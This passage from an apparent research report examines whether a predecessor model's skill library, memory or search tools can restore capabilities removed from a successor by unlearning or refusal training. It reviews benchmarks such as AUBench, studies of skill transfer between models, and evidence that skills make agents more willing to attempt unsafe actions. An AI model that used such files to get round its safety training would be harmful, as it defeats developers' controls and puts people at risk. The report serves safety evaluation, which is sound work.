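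For the same card, UK AISI tested monitorability, which is how well overseers can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning. It ran four tests without agents and could not complete the agent tests it had planned to use. The institute noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. An external team with limited time is unlikely to spend days collecting a realistic skill library before testing.

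METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. Its findings agreed with the company's judgement that the risk from automated AI research was low. Anthropic writes that its external testers may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, which controls for refusals. To control for an inherited skill library as well, the developer would have to give testers the library's files along with the model.

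Developers' published accounts of their tests may not reveal whether a model had access to its inherited skill library. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these accounts. In one entry on cyber evaluations, a system card receives credit for describing its environment and elicitation set-up, such as a Linux machine without a display and a tool harness, and for reporting benchmarks, baselines and quantitative measures. A developer could supply all of this without mentioning whether the skill folder was empty.

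### Why evaluators leave the library out

The strongest practical reason for testing a model without its inherited skill library is that developers often cannot see the library. Customers keep skills in private code repositories and on their own servers, and the files may describe internal networks or contain trade secrets. Before release, no customer has used the new model, so the developer would have to guess which existing skill folders customers will attach to it. Even with permission to look, the developer would find thousands of different libraries, none of them typical.

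Frequent releases add to the work. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated from 19 May to 2 September 2026. A customer who kept one library and always switched to the newest of these models would have passed the library to a new model three times in under four months. Testing every version with no library and with five sample libraries would take six times as many runs as testing with no library alone, and a single run can last more than a day, as Astra's attack on the browser did.

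Libraries can also spoil a benchmark. If A has worked on the test tasks, or on public copies of them, its skill files may contain the answers. A high joint score would then reflect stored solutions rather than the ability to attack a new target. OpenAI already faces this problem with knowledge in the weights, so it built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. An evaluator who adds a library would need to check that none of its files deals with the flaws or was written after their disclosure.

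Security restrictions also make it harder to include a skill library in tests. OpenAI ran an offline version of ExploitGym that prevents the model from installing software during a run. These limits make it harder for the model to cheat or escape the test environment. Many stored scripts depend on software packages or a network connection, so they would fail in this test even if they worked in deployment. Loosening the limits to let the scripts run would make a test of hacking ability more dangerous.

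These reasons are weaker when the developer hosts the agent itself or supplies skills with its harness. OpenAI tested the reviewer that blocks unsafe commands on records from its own employees' dots, with identifying details removed. It edited some records so that an action became forbidden, and replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer would refuse them. Staff folders and memories could similarly supply material for a capability test. They would not represent every customer, but the developer could obtain them before release without asking anyone outside the company.

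## What unlearning removes and what memory and tools restore

Models that have had facts removed often give the removed answers again once they have search tools. The evidence that stored memory has the same effect is weaker and less consistent. These experiments used harmless material, such as invented authors, celebrities and the Harry Potter books, but they give a first estimate of how misleading B's isolated score might be.

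### How the methods suppress an answer

Unlearning methods train a model on examples of what it should forget and usually also on examples of what it should keep. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as

L = L_forget(D_f) + λ · L_retain(D_r).

Here D_f is the forget set, D_r is the retain set, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the retain set counts. Common methods fill in the terms differently:

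- Gradient difference (GD) reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that correct answers become less likely, and trains normally on the retain set.
- KL minimisation treats the forget set in the same way. On the retain set, it penalises the model for departing from the original model's next-word probabilities. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities.
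- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes each forget-set answer less likely than it was under the original model. The pressure weakens as the answer's probability falls, which makes training more stable. The basic version has no retain term.

All of these methods train the model on questions without memory or tools. They make the correct answer unlikely in that setting, but the information may still be in the weights.

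### AUBench

Lin and colleagues built AUBench to test unlearned models with memory and search. They define an agent's recoverability as

Rec(A) = the maximum, over c and α, of E[S(x; c, α)].

In this formula, x is a question from the forget set, c is a condition such as answering with memory attached, and α is a permitted way of prompting the agent or using its tools. S measures how much of the removed knowledge the agent recovers, and E is the average over questions. An unlearned agent must keep recoverability below one limit and its loss of performance on retained knowledge below another, so it cannot pass by refusing every question.

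The questions come from TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors are invented, a model should know about them only from fine-tuning on these questions. Lin and colleagues used the unlearning methods GD, KL and NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B forget ten of the authors. They then asked 200 questions about those ten and 3,800 about the rest.

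Each unlearned model answered questions under four conditions: alone, with memory, with search, and with both. Mem0, the memory program, retrieves stored records that match the question and adds them to the prompt. The search tool covers a fixed local collection of pages instead of the live web. An answer's F1 score is twice the number of words it shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. Each cell below gives the average F1 score, as a percentage, on the forget set and then on the retain set.

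| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 49.8 / 50.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama, GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, original | 43.6 / 43.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
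| Qwen, GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

When Qwen answered alone, KL appeared to be the most effective method, cutting the forget-set score from 43.6 to 16.8. But the score rose to 30.1 with memory and 36.9 with both memory and search, making KL the worst of the three methods in the full agent. A developer who chose a method by testing the model alone on the forget set would have chosen the one that leaked most. The retain score for the model alone was a warning sign, because KL had cut it from 43.4 to 19.1, so the model did almost as badly on authors it should have remembered.

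If we judge each method by its worst tested condition, GD is the safest for Qwen at 22.0, followed by NPO at 27.5 and KL at 36.9. These figures are lower bounds on recoverability because Lin and colleagues used the same prompt for every method instead of searching for the strategy that recovers the most.

The forgetting was also uneven, which the averages don't show. NPO cut Qwen's score on questions about the authors' names from 51.0 to 1.7, but its score on questions about their parents fell only from 46.1 to 31.0. These two categories have only 10 and 20 questions, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a model that has lost part of a topic may need a file to supply only the missing part.

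### Where memory and search did not help

Llama's average forget-set score across the three methods rose only from 39.5 to 40.9 with memory, partly because GD and KL had removed little from Llama. NPO had cut Llama's score by about 23 points, and memory restored five of them.

Search alone lowered the scores of every unlearned model on both sets. The average fell from 29.7 to 12.9 on the forget set and from 34.9 to 17.3 on the retain set, so the agents got worse at answering in general. Qwen with GD returned an empty answer to 58% of forget-set questions. Llama with GD or KL searched on 96% of those questions and always answered, but poorly. Lin and colleagues suggest that Llama's altered weights conflicted with the search results. In one case, Qwen with NPO was asked about an author called Raven Marais and answered about somebody called Simon Makoni.

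After unlearning with GD or NPO, Qwen scored lower on the forget set in the full agent than alone, and much higher on the retain set, as a developer would want. With KL, the forget-set score rose from 30.1 to 36.9. Search results don't explain this rise, because the agent called the search tool on only 0.5% of forget-set questions. Merely offering the tool changes the model's instructions, which may have affected its answers.

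### What the memory contained

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore access to removed knowledge. But in a figure caption, they write that neither the memory bank nor the search pages contain any record of what the models were meant to forget. This conflicts with their description of the dataset, in which the search collection has records for all 200 authors and the memory comes from the same profiles.

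The scores fit the caption better. With memory, Qwen's average score rose by about 26 points on the retain set and 7 on the forget set, while Llama's rose by 18 and 1. A memory that covered every author might have helped both sets about equally. A memory that covered only the retained authors may still have raised the forget-set score by showing a damaged model how to word a good answer. Alternatively, the memory may have covered everyone, but the models had become worse at using facts they had unlearned, as Peng and colleagues found in their experiments.

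At least one specific fact returned. Without memory, Qwen with NPO left out the parents' jobs when it answered a question about Raven Marais's early life. With memory, it correctly mentioned that the mother was a zoologist. The memory may have held this fact, in which case the developer would need to clean the memory. Or the text from memory may have helped the model produce a fact still in its weights, which would require further unlearning.

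Lin and colleagues did not test the original models with memory, which would have shown how much of the unlearning remained when both versions had the same records. They also describe a comparison model trained only on the retained authors but do not report its scores, which would show how high an agent can score with no knowledge of the missing authors. The answer that left out both parents' jobs still scored 22.5, close to Qwen's average of 21.9 after NPO, so shared phrasing may account for much of a score around 20. F1 can also give a correct answer a low score if it is worded differently.

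AUBench gives good evidence that the ranking of unlearning methods can change once a model is part of an agent, but much weaker evidence that memory brought the removed facts back.

### What search tools restored

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tools to original and unlearned models, which allows a fairer comparison. They tested knowledge of the Harry Potter books with the MUSE benchmark and knowledge of famous people with RWKU. The tools included web search, a database of passages from the books and another of summaries about public figures, so the models could often look up the answers. On RWKU, the score measures how much of the reference answer appears, in the right order, in the model's reply. The table gives forget-set scores before and after unlearning with NPO.

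| Benchmark and model | Original, alone | Unlearned, alone | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 |

Unlearning with NPO cut Qwen-3-4B's MUSE score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8. On RWKU, unlearning cut the score from 57.7 to 44.6, and tools raised it to 68.6, above the original model's score without tools. The original model scored 74.6 with tools, so unlearning lowered the RWKU score by 13.1 points without tools but by only 6.0 with them.

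The effect of unlearning shrinks by more than half in every row of the table. For Qwen-3-8B, it almost disappears, from 29.9 points to 0.7. In the invented example of models A and B, attaching A's library to both reduced the effect of retraining from 45 points to 33, a proportionally smaller drop than any in the table. However, looking up a fact is easier than carrying out a break-in, so the real effect of a skill library could be smaller.

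Three other unlearning methods showed the same pattern on Qwen-3-4B. One trained the model to reply that it did not know the answer, which is close to refusal training. That model scored 42.9 on RWKU without tools and 67.5 with them.

The tools caused most of the recovery. When Chen and colleagues ran the NPO version of Qwen-3-4B in the agent harness with the tools switched off, it scored 45.8, barely above the 44.6 it scored outside the harness.

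The agent had instructions to use tools when it was unsure, and unlearning generally increased tool use on forget-set questions. After NPO, Qwen-3-4B called a tool on 76.6% of those questions. B might likewise open A's skill files when A would have worked without them.

Some of the recovered answers may have come from the model's weights. One question described the themes of King's stories and asked where he was born. Without tools, the unlearned model gave Robert Louis Stevenson's birthplace. With tools, it searched, reported finding nothing specific about the author's birthplace, and then gave the correct answer, Portland, Maine, from "general knowledge". The fact had apparently survived unlearning, even though the model didn't produce it when asked without tools.

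### Training an agent not to recover the answer

Chen and colleagues then added a second training stage to discourage agents from recovering removed facts. For each question, the model makes four attempts in a simulated environment with tools. A separate model reads the tool calls, their results and the final reply, then scores the attempt. On a forget-set question, a refusal or uninformative reply earns 1 point, a risky search that exposes no answer loses half a point, and a reply that reveals the answer loses 2. On other questions, a correct answer earns 1 point and an unnecessary refusal loses 1. Training raises the probability of attempts that score above the average of the four. A penalty keeps the model close to the version that NPO produced.

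The second stage cut Qwen-3-4B's RWKU forget-set score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, close to the 44.6 that the unlearned model scored alone. It also lowered the model's score on neighbouring facts, which are related to the forgotten people but should be retained, from 60.6 to 55.8. This trade-off did not appear in Qwen-3-8B, whose forget-set score fell from 86.0 to 33.8 while its neighbour score rose from 80.7 to 85.7. Training Qwen-3-4B on fixed refusals was quicker and lowered the neighbour score by only 1.8 points, but it left the forget-set score at 59.9.

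The protection held when Chen and colleagues replaced several search tools with similar ones that the model had not seen in training. It was weaker when the prompt required the agent to retrieve information before answering. The agent's forget-set score then rose to 59.6, compared with 89.9 for the agent without the second stage. The test on unseen questions used only 19 questions about Stephen King.

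In this study, the developer releases the model and another company chooses its prompts and tools. A developer whose customers attach their own skill libraries is in a similar position. It could try to train B to decline A's hazardous skills, but it would need to know which skills to cover, and other models could still use the files. Hazardous skills may also be harder to recognise than questions about a named celebrity, because some, such as scanning a network for weaknesses, are part of ordinary security work.

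### Backflow

Cleaning the files without changing the weights can fail too. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "backflow" for a loop between an agent's weights and its memory. If a developer deletes a fact from memory but leaves it in the weights, the agent can reproduce it in later work and save it as a new record. If the developer removes the fact from the weights but leaves it in memory, the harness can put it back into the model's context. The fact can also return to the weights if the developer later trains the model on the agent's records.

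The same loop could affect a skill library. If the developer deleted A's hazardous skills but kept A in service, A could write them again.

Wang and colleagues propose cleaning the memory first and then the weights. Their system records which memories each summary or other entry came from. When it deletes a memory, it also deletes entries that depended only on that memory and keeps those with other surviving sources. The developer then trains the model to answer forget-set questions much as a randomly initialised model would. The aim is to make the model uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

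A skill library might need a stricter deletion rule. Suppose A wrote a skill from the records of ten ordinary maintenance jobs and one break-in. If the system deleted the break-in record, the skill would stay in the library because it would still have ten sources.

Wang and colleagues tested their method with medical exam questions on an 8-billion-parameter medical model. Accuracy on the 100 questions targeted for unlearning fell from 89.3% to 73.0%, while accuracy on other questions from the same source stayed above 90%. Unlearning only in the weights lowered accuracy on the targeted questions to 74.3%, so cleaning the memory as well made little difference to this score. Cleaning only the memory lowered it to 85.7%. General medical knowledge can supply many exam answers, so 73% accuracy does not mean that the model retains the targeted questions.

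These figures compare removal methods and do not measure backflow. The evidence for the loop is a diagnostic case study, which cannot show how often removed content returns to a cleaned memory or how long that takes.

### When examples in the prompt restored nothing

Xu and colleagues report a case in which changing the prompt restored almost none of what a model had unlearned. They put Yi-6B through 100 successive unlearning requests, using a version of GD without the retain term. The forget set consisted of research abstracts and code. Accuracy on it fell from 78.9% to zero. Placing five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised accuracy to 0.01%. Rewording the input raised it to 0.03%, as did a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. Brief further training on the forget set restored accuracy to 78.2%.

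The model in this test had lost far more than the forget set, so the result is weak evidence that B could not use A's files. Xu and colleagues class the case as catastrophic forgetting, in which the model also loses knowledge it was meant to retain. With the same method and a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 39.6% to zero. A developer would have little reason to release such a model.

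The five examples also came from the whole forget set, so the prompt may not have contained the text needed for the task, whereas an inherited skill library could contain the exact procedure. After a single unlearning request, several methods lower retained accuracy by only a few points, which leaves a model closer to one a developer might release. But the published comparison of prompts covers only the collapsed model.

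After unlearning, further training on unrelated text, in the same quantity as the forget set, brought accuracy on the forget set back to 65.7%. A test run after unlearning may therefore no longer describe the released model if the developer trains it further for some other purpose.

### From facts to hazardous procedures

These studies all test whether a model can recall or reproduce information. None uses hazardous procedures, although researchers do study unlearning for hazardous knowledge. Xu and colleagues cite WMDP, a 2024 benchmark for reducing malicious use through unlearning, and test RMU, a method from the same work. However, they apply RMU to ordinary abstracts and code, and they do not test the resulting models with memory or tools.

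Chen and colleagues came closer to testing procedures in a small check of 40 tasks. The tasks involved kinds of tools that the second training stage had not included, such as an airline-booking system and a simulated command line. The original model got 80.0% right, compared with 92.5% after NPO and 87.5% after both stages. Unlearning facts about famous people had not damaged the model's general ability to operate tools, which B would need to run A's scripts. But none of the tasks depended on anything the model had unlearned, so the check cannot show whether a model can carry out a procedure after unlearning it.

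## How well skills written by one model work in another

For A's files to raise B's score, B must be able to use procedures it did not write. Researchers have tested this with dozens of pairs of models on ordinary tasks such as household simulations, mathematics and spreadsheets. Borrowed skills usually help, and some models do better with another model's skills than with their own. In a minority of cases, a model scores lower with borrowed skills than with none.

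### How the experiments work

Researchers split a benchmark into training tasks and test tasks, which keeps the test answers out of the library. One model attempts the training tasks, and a program turns the records of its attempts into skills. The researchers then freeze the library so nobody can tailor it to the next model. A second model attempts the test tasks with and without the library, in the same harness.

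In the notation of the earlier worked example, the gain from transfer is

S(executor, author's library) − S(executor, none).

Some studies also measure S(executor, its own library), the same check that separated inheritance from the benefit of having any library in that example.

The studies differ in how they give skills to the executor. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) put the full text of every skill into the prompt, so the executor saw all of them. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) listed only each skill's description and inputs, and the executor decided whether to call it. B would be in the second situation in most harnesses, so it could miss a skill that an executor in *WikiSkill* would have used.

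### Libraries that helped other models

In *SKILL-DISCO*, GPT-4o wrote a library that raised the small model Qwen3.5-9B's score on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, from 54.5% to 98.5%. The system first rewrites each of GPT-4o's successful runs as a program, with variables in place of particular objects. It then splits the programs into smaller operations and groups those with the same structure. For example, one run might look for a book in some drawers and another for a mug on some shelves, but both go to each place in turn, open it if it opens, and check for the object until they find it. The system writes each common operation as a Python function, tests it on separate tasks, and discards it if it still fails after several rewrites.

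This process produced five skills for ALFWorld and 20 for WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Guo and colleagues gave the same skill files to GPT-4o and five other models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Executor | ALFWorld, no library | ALFWorld, GPT-4o's library | WebArena, no library | WebArena, GPT-4o's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2 | 91.0 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
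| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 | 98.5 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 94.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8 | 98.5 | 32.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0 | 98.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o (author) | 96.3 | 99.3 | 23.9 | 29.1 |

Guo and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5-9B, using a skill library written by GPT-4o, beat GPT-4o's score of 96.3%. However, GPT-4o got that score without the library. With it, GPT-4o solved 133 of the 134 tasks (99.3%), one more than Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B's improvement with the library, from 73 tasks to 132, is much stronger evidence of transfer than its three-task lead over GPT-4o without the library. The gains on WebArena were smaller, and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing there.

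Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMentor*, tested the most pairs of models. They trained a small model, the Mentor, to look for tasks that a stronger model could do and a given executor could not. The Mentor then wrote a skill to correct the failure, and the skill entered the library only if it greatly improved the executor's score on that task. Bao and colleagues built a library around each of eight executors and tried every library with every executor. They ran these tests on AppWorld, which has long tasks in a set of simulated apps, and on BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

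On each benchmark, all 64 combinations of executor and library beat the executor's score without skills. But libraries worked much better when moved from a smaller model to a larger one than the reverse. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-9B scored 30.0% with no skills, 41.0% with its own library and 41.3% with the library built around Qwen3.5-0.6B. The smaller model scored 13.6% with no skills and 24.3% with its own library, but only 17.1% with the library built around Qwen3.5-9B. A Mentor wrote every library, so these results compare libraries by which executor's mistakes they correct, not by which executor wrote them.

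*WikiSkill* also found that skills written by a weak model can help a strong one. In that system, one agent keeps permanent notes on what worked and failed in training, and another uses them to propose a new skill or an edit to an existing one. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. Tang and colleagues repeated the process three times for each library and averaged the scores. The table gives results for three executors on LiveMath, a set of mathematics problems, and SpreadSheet, a set of spreadsheet tasks.

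| Executor | Tasks | No skills | Qwen-3.5-4B's skills | Qwen-3.6-27B's skills | Its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | LiveMath | 33.0 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | SpreadSheet | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | LiveMath | 33.9 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | SpreadSheet | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | LiveMath | 28.2 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
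| Qwen-3.5-9B | SpreadSheet | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 33.6 |

Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest model in the study, wrote mathematics skills that raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. With the same skills, Qwen-3.5-4B itself reached only 49.7%. But its spreadsheet skills cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. Across all five benchmarks, models using another model's skills beat their no-skill score in 49 of 56 combinations. The seven exceptions all involved spreadsheets or long documents, and three of them were drops of less than one point.

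On the long-document tasks, a small model could find a good procedure without being able to carry it out well. Qwen-3.5-4B's skills lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues examined the runs and found that smaller models lost track of the search instructions in long texts and went back to their usual way of reading, while larger models followed them.

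Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, report a similar result for screenwriting. They reduced professional scripts for short dramas to plot outlines and had a model rebuild each script from its outline. One agent compared the rebuilt script with the original, and another turned the differences into written rules. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote scripts for unseen stories using either its own rules or those of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It did significantly better with Sonnet's rules on five of the six measures for which a higher or lower score counted as better. The measures count habits such as opening on a conflict or describing thoughts that a camera cannot film, so better scores do not show that the scripts were better overall.

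### Skills that made weaker models worse

The main evidence against easy transfer comes from *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Lan, Wang and colleagues gave weaker models public skills, including Anthropic's skill for Excel files, that had improved two strong models' scores by 1.3 to 8.5 points. The strong models had not written these skills, so the study tests whether a skill that helps a strong model also helps a weaker one.

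The tasks were spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), questions about old US Treasury documents (OfficeQA) and data analysis (DABench). The last column of the table gives the score after Lan and colleagues adapted the skill to the weaker model.

| Weaker model | Tasks | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | OfficeQA | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
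| gpt-4.1-mini | DABench | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | OfficeQA | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | DABench | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SpreadsheetBench | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | DABench | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

The weaker model scored lower with the original skill than with no skill in six of the eight cases. With the adapted skill, it scored higher than with no skill in all eight. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. For example, gpt-4.1-mini answered 12 of the 70 OfficeQA test questions correctly with no skill, six with the original skill and 13 with the adapted one.

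### Missing steps and unhelpful ones

Lan and colleagues attribute the losses to steps that skills leave out. A strong model inspects its input and checks its result even when the skill doesn't say to, whereas a weak model often skips these steps. In one spreadsheet task, gpt-4.1-mini checked only that the workbook recalculated without errors, when it should have reopened the file and looked at the cells it had edited.

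To find such gaps, their system turns each run into a list of steps and labels every step with a general role, such as "validate", and a specific description. It then lines up the strong and weak models' lists as cheaply as possible. A step with no partner costs 1. A matched pair costs nothing if both labels agree and between 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The distance between two runs with m and n steps is

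distance = (cost of the cheapest alignment) / (m + n).

Two runs of five steps each with an alignment cost of 4 are 4/10 = 0.40 apart. A diagnosing agent looks for gaps that matter across tasks, and a patching agent edits the skill to close them, leaving the weak model's weights unchanged. The edit may add a required step, forbid a harmful one or change the order. The weak model then tries again, for up to six rounds, and the system keeps the version of the skill that scores best on separate tasks.

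The distances complicate the explanation a little. With the original skill, the distance between gpt-5.4-mini's procedure on SpreadsheetBench and the strong model's fell from 0.227 to 0.111, but gpt-5.4-mini's score also fell, from 48.0% to 39.5%. The distance formula uses only the labels, so a careless check counts the same as a careful one. A weak model can apparently copy the outline of a good procedure but still fail by carrying out the steps badly.

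Lan and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a skill cannot give a model an ability it lacks entirely. But the extra instructions helped the strong model gpt-5.4 as well as the weak models. It scored 67.5% on SpreadsheetBench with the original skill and 76.5% or 81.3% with the adapted ones, depending on which weak model the skill was adapted for. It had evidently been performing some of the unwritten steps inconsistently.

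Overly detailed instructions can also hurt performance. The spreadsheet skills that hurt Gemini-3.5-Flash included instructions to use single-line Python commands and fixed rules for converting text. These workarounds kept Qwen-3.5-4B from making errors, but they prevented Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skills also split diagnosis into many small tool calls, which could use up Gemini's allowance before it finished the task. The mathematics skills seem to have transferred better because they described general methods.

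### Code and prose

Skills written as executable code leave fewer steps for the model using them to get wrong. On ALFWorld, each call to one of GPT-4o's functions carried out 5.6 basic actions on average, and one call carried out 33. Qwen3.5-9B needed 3.4 turns per task with the library and 10.8 without it. The code searched the room, so the small model didn't have to remember which drawers it had opened.

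Guo and colleagues also tested the same procedures as written descriptions. GPT-4o scored 96.3% with neither descriptions nor code, 97.0% with the descriptions and 99.3% with the code. Because its score was already high with neither, this comparison understates what code might do for a weaker model. Nobody tested Qwen3.5-9B with the descriptions, so we don't know how much of its improvement came from having the procedures as code.

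Writing skills as code does not guarantee a useful library. An earlier method that also writes skills as programs produced 110 skills for ALFWorld, and 75.3% of its skill calls ended in an error. When Guo and colleagues skipped the step that merges similar operations, they got 43 overlapping skills instead of five. GPT-4o scored 53.0% with this larger library, far below its score with no library, partly because it called the wrong version of a skill. A library that has grown for months without much maintenance may be more like the 43-skill library than the five-skill one.

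The checks on new skills can matter as much as the choice of models. *SkillCommit*, which reruns the original tasks to check that a skill still solves them, compared its method with six others under three pairings of author and executor. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote the skills for Qwen3.5-9B, the executor averaged 36.9% across six sets of tasks with no skills. *SkillCommit*'s library raised that average to 69.6%, but two of the other methods lowered it. On questions about airline rules, one method cut the executor's score from 55% to 14%, while *SkillCommit* raised it to 81%.

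This helps reconcile *Skill Transfer* with the more positive studies. In most of those, a program wrote skills from tasks like the ones in the test and kept only those that passed a check. Lan and colleagues began with general-purpose skills from public collections, which had not been selected this way for the test tasks. An inherited library could resemble either kind. Its skills would come from the organisation's own work, so they would fit later tasks of the same sort, but the organisation might never have tested them.

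### Learning from mistakes and from successes

A skill library built from a model's own mistakes tends to omit whatever that model did well. Bao and colleagues use this to explain why strong models' libraries helped weak models so little. Qwen3.5-9B made fewer kinds of error than Qwen3.5-4B, so its AppWorld library had 29 skills, compared with 42 for the smaller model. It lacked skills for the mistakes that only the smaller model made. A weaker model's library covers basic errors that a stronger model may still make occasionally.

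The screenwriting study supports the same explanation. Without a library, Opus used 8.8 words of heightened drama per episode, close to the 9.2 in professional scripts, while Sonnet used 3.3. Opus therefore wrote few rules about such basics, and Sonnet wrote many strict ones. Opus did better with its own library on only one measure, ending an episode in the middle of the action. It did this in only 46% of episodes without a library, so Li and colleagues' method produced rules for it, and the rate rose to 73%.

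*SKILL-DISCO* learns only from successful runs. GPT-4o solved almost all the household tasks, and the library recorded the whole procedure, including the parts that were easy for GPT-4o. This may be another reason a strong author helped weak executors so much more in that study than in *SkillMentor*.

### A stronger successor with one weakness

All the tasks in these studies were harmless, and none of the executors had undergone unlearning, so applying the results to model B is an inference. B could also be stronger than A in general and weak in only one area, whereas the weak models in these experiments were small and had broader limits.

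The invented gain in the worked example, from 15% to 42%, is within the range these studies observed. Among executors that started at roughly 10% to 20%, the effect of using skills they had not written ranged from a 12-point loss (Qwen3.5-2B on data analysis) to a 47-point gain (Qwen3.5-9B on a legal classification task in *SkillCommit*). This range is too wide to predict B's score, but it shows that a low isolated score doesn't guarantee a low joint score.

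B's general strength should help it with the kind of omission Lan and colleagues describe. Reopening a file to confirm a change is a habit useful in almost any task, and a developer would have no reason to remove it. B would struggle more if A had left out a step that depends on the removed knowledge. A might have written "adjust the settings if the first attempt fails" because it could choose which settings to try, and B might not be able to.

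How much A's library helps B would then depend heavily on how it was written. If A wrote skills only after failing, its files would contain the least about the hazardous tasks it found easy, which are the ones a developer would most want B to be unable to do. If the system saved successful runs, as *SKILL-DISCO* and Voyager do, the files would contain those procedures in full. If several generations of models wrote the library, a weaker predecessor might have struggled with the tasks A found easy and recorded the basics, much as Sonnet did for Opus, so the oldest files could be more useful to B than the newest.

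Even if B works poorly with A's skills at first, someone could adapt the skills to B. An operator who noticed the problem after switching models might run a tool like Lan and colleagues' as routine maintenance, and evaluators could do the same as part of elicitation. The tool needs examples of a strong model completing the tasks. If the developer kept records of A's runs, those could serve as the examples even after A was no longer available.

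## What skills change on harmful tasks

A skill can make an agent better at a harmful task. It can also make the agent more willing to attempt a task that it would otherwise refuse. The chance that a harmful request succeeds depends on both:

P(agent completes the task) = P(agent attempts it) × P(agent succeeds, given an attempt).

Suppose the developer had trained B to refuse hacking requests without removing its ability to hack. To use invented numbers, B with an empty skill folder might attempt 5% of harmful requests and succeed in 60% of those attempts, so it would complete 3% of the requests. If A's library raised these rates to 20% and 75%, B would complete 15%. A test that measured only refusals or only ability would miss part of this increase.

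Skills produce sizeable gains on ordinary security and science tasks, but a controlled hacking experiment found no clear benefit. The evidence on willingness is more worrying, because agents took more unsafe actions when they had skills that fitted the request, even when the skills were harmless. None of the studies below tested a retrained model with its predecessor's skills, so applying their results to B is an inference.

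### Gains on expert tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 pairings of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each pairing attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected for that task. Automatic tests marked the results. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, the 16.6-point gain mentioned earlier. All 18 pairings improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

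The 16.2-point gain that some papers quote comes from the benchmark's first version. *SoK* reports that skills raised the average there from 24.3% to 40.6% across seven pairings. Skills lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points. The worst losses came on tasks the models already did well, where the skills gave conflicting guidance.

In the current version, skills raised the pass rate from 29.5% to 48.4% in cybersecurity and from 42.0% to 70.8% in natural science, but by only 9.7 points in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the training data contained few examples of specialised procedures. If so, B might gain more than average in the field it has lost. However, the benchmark has only seven security tasks, and all of its tasks are legitimate work.

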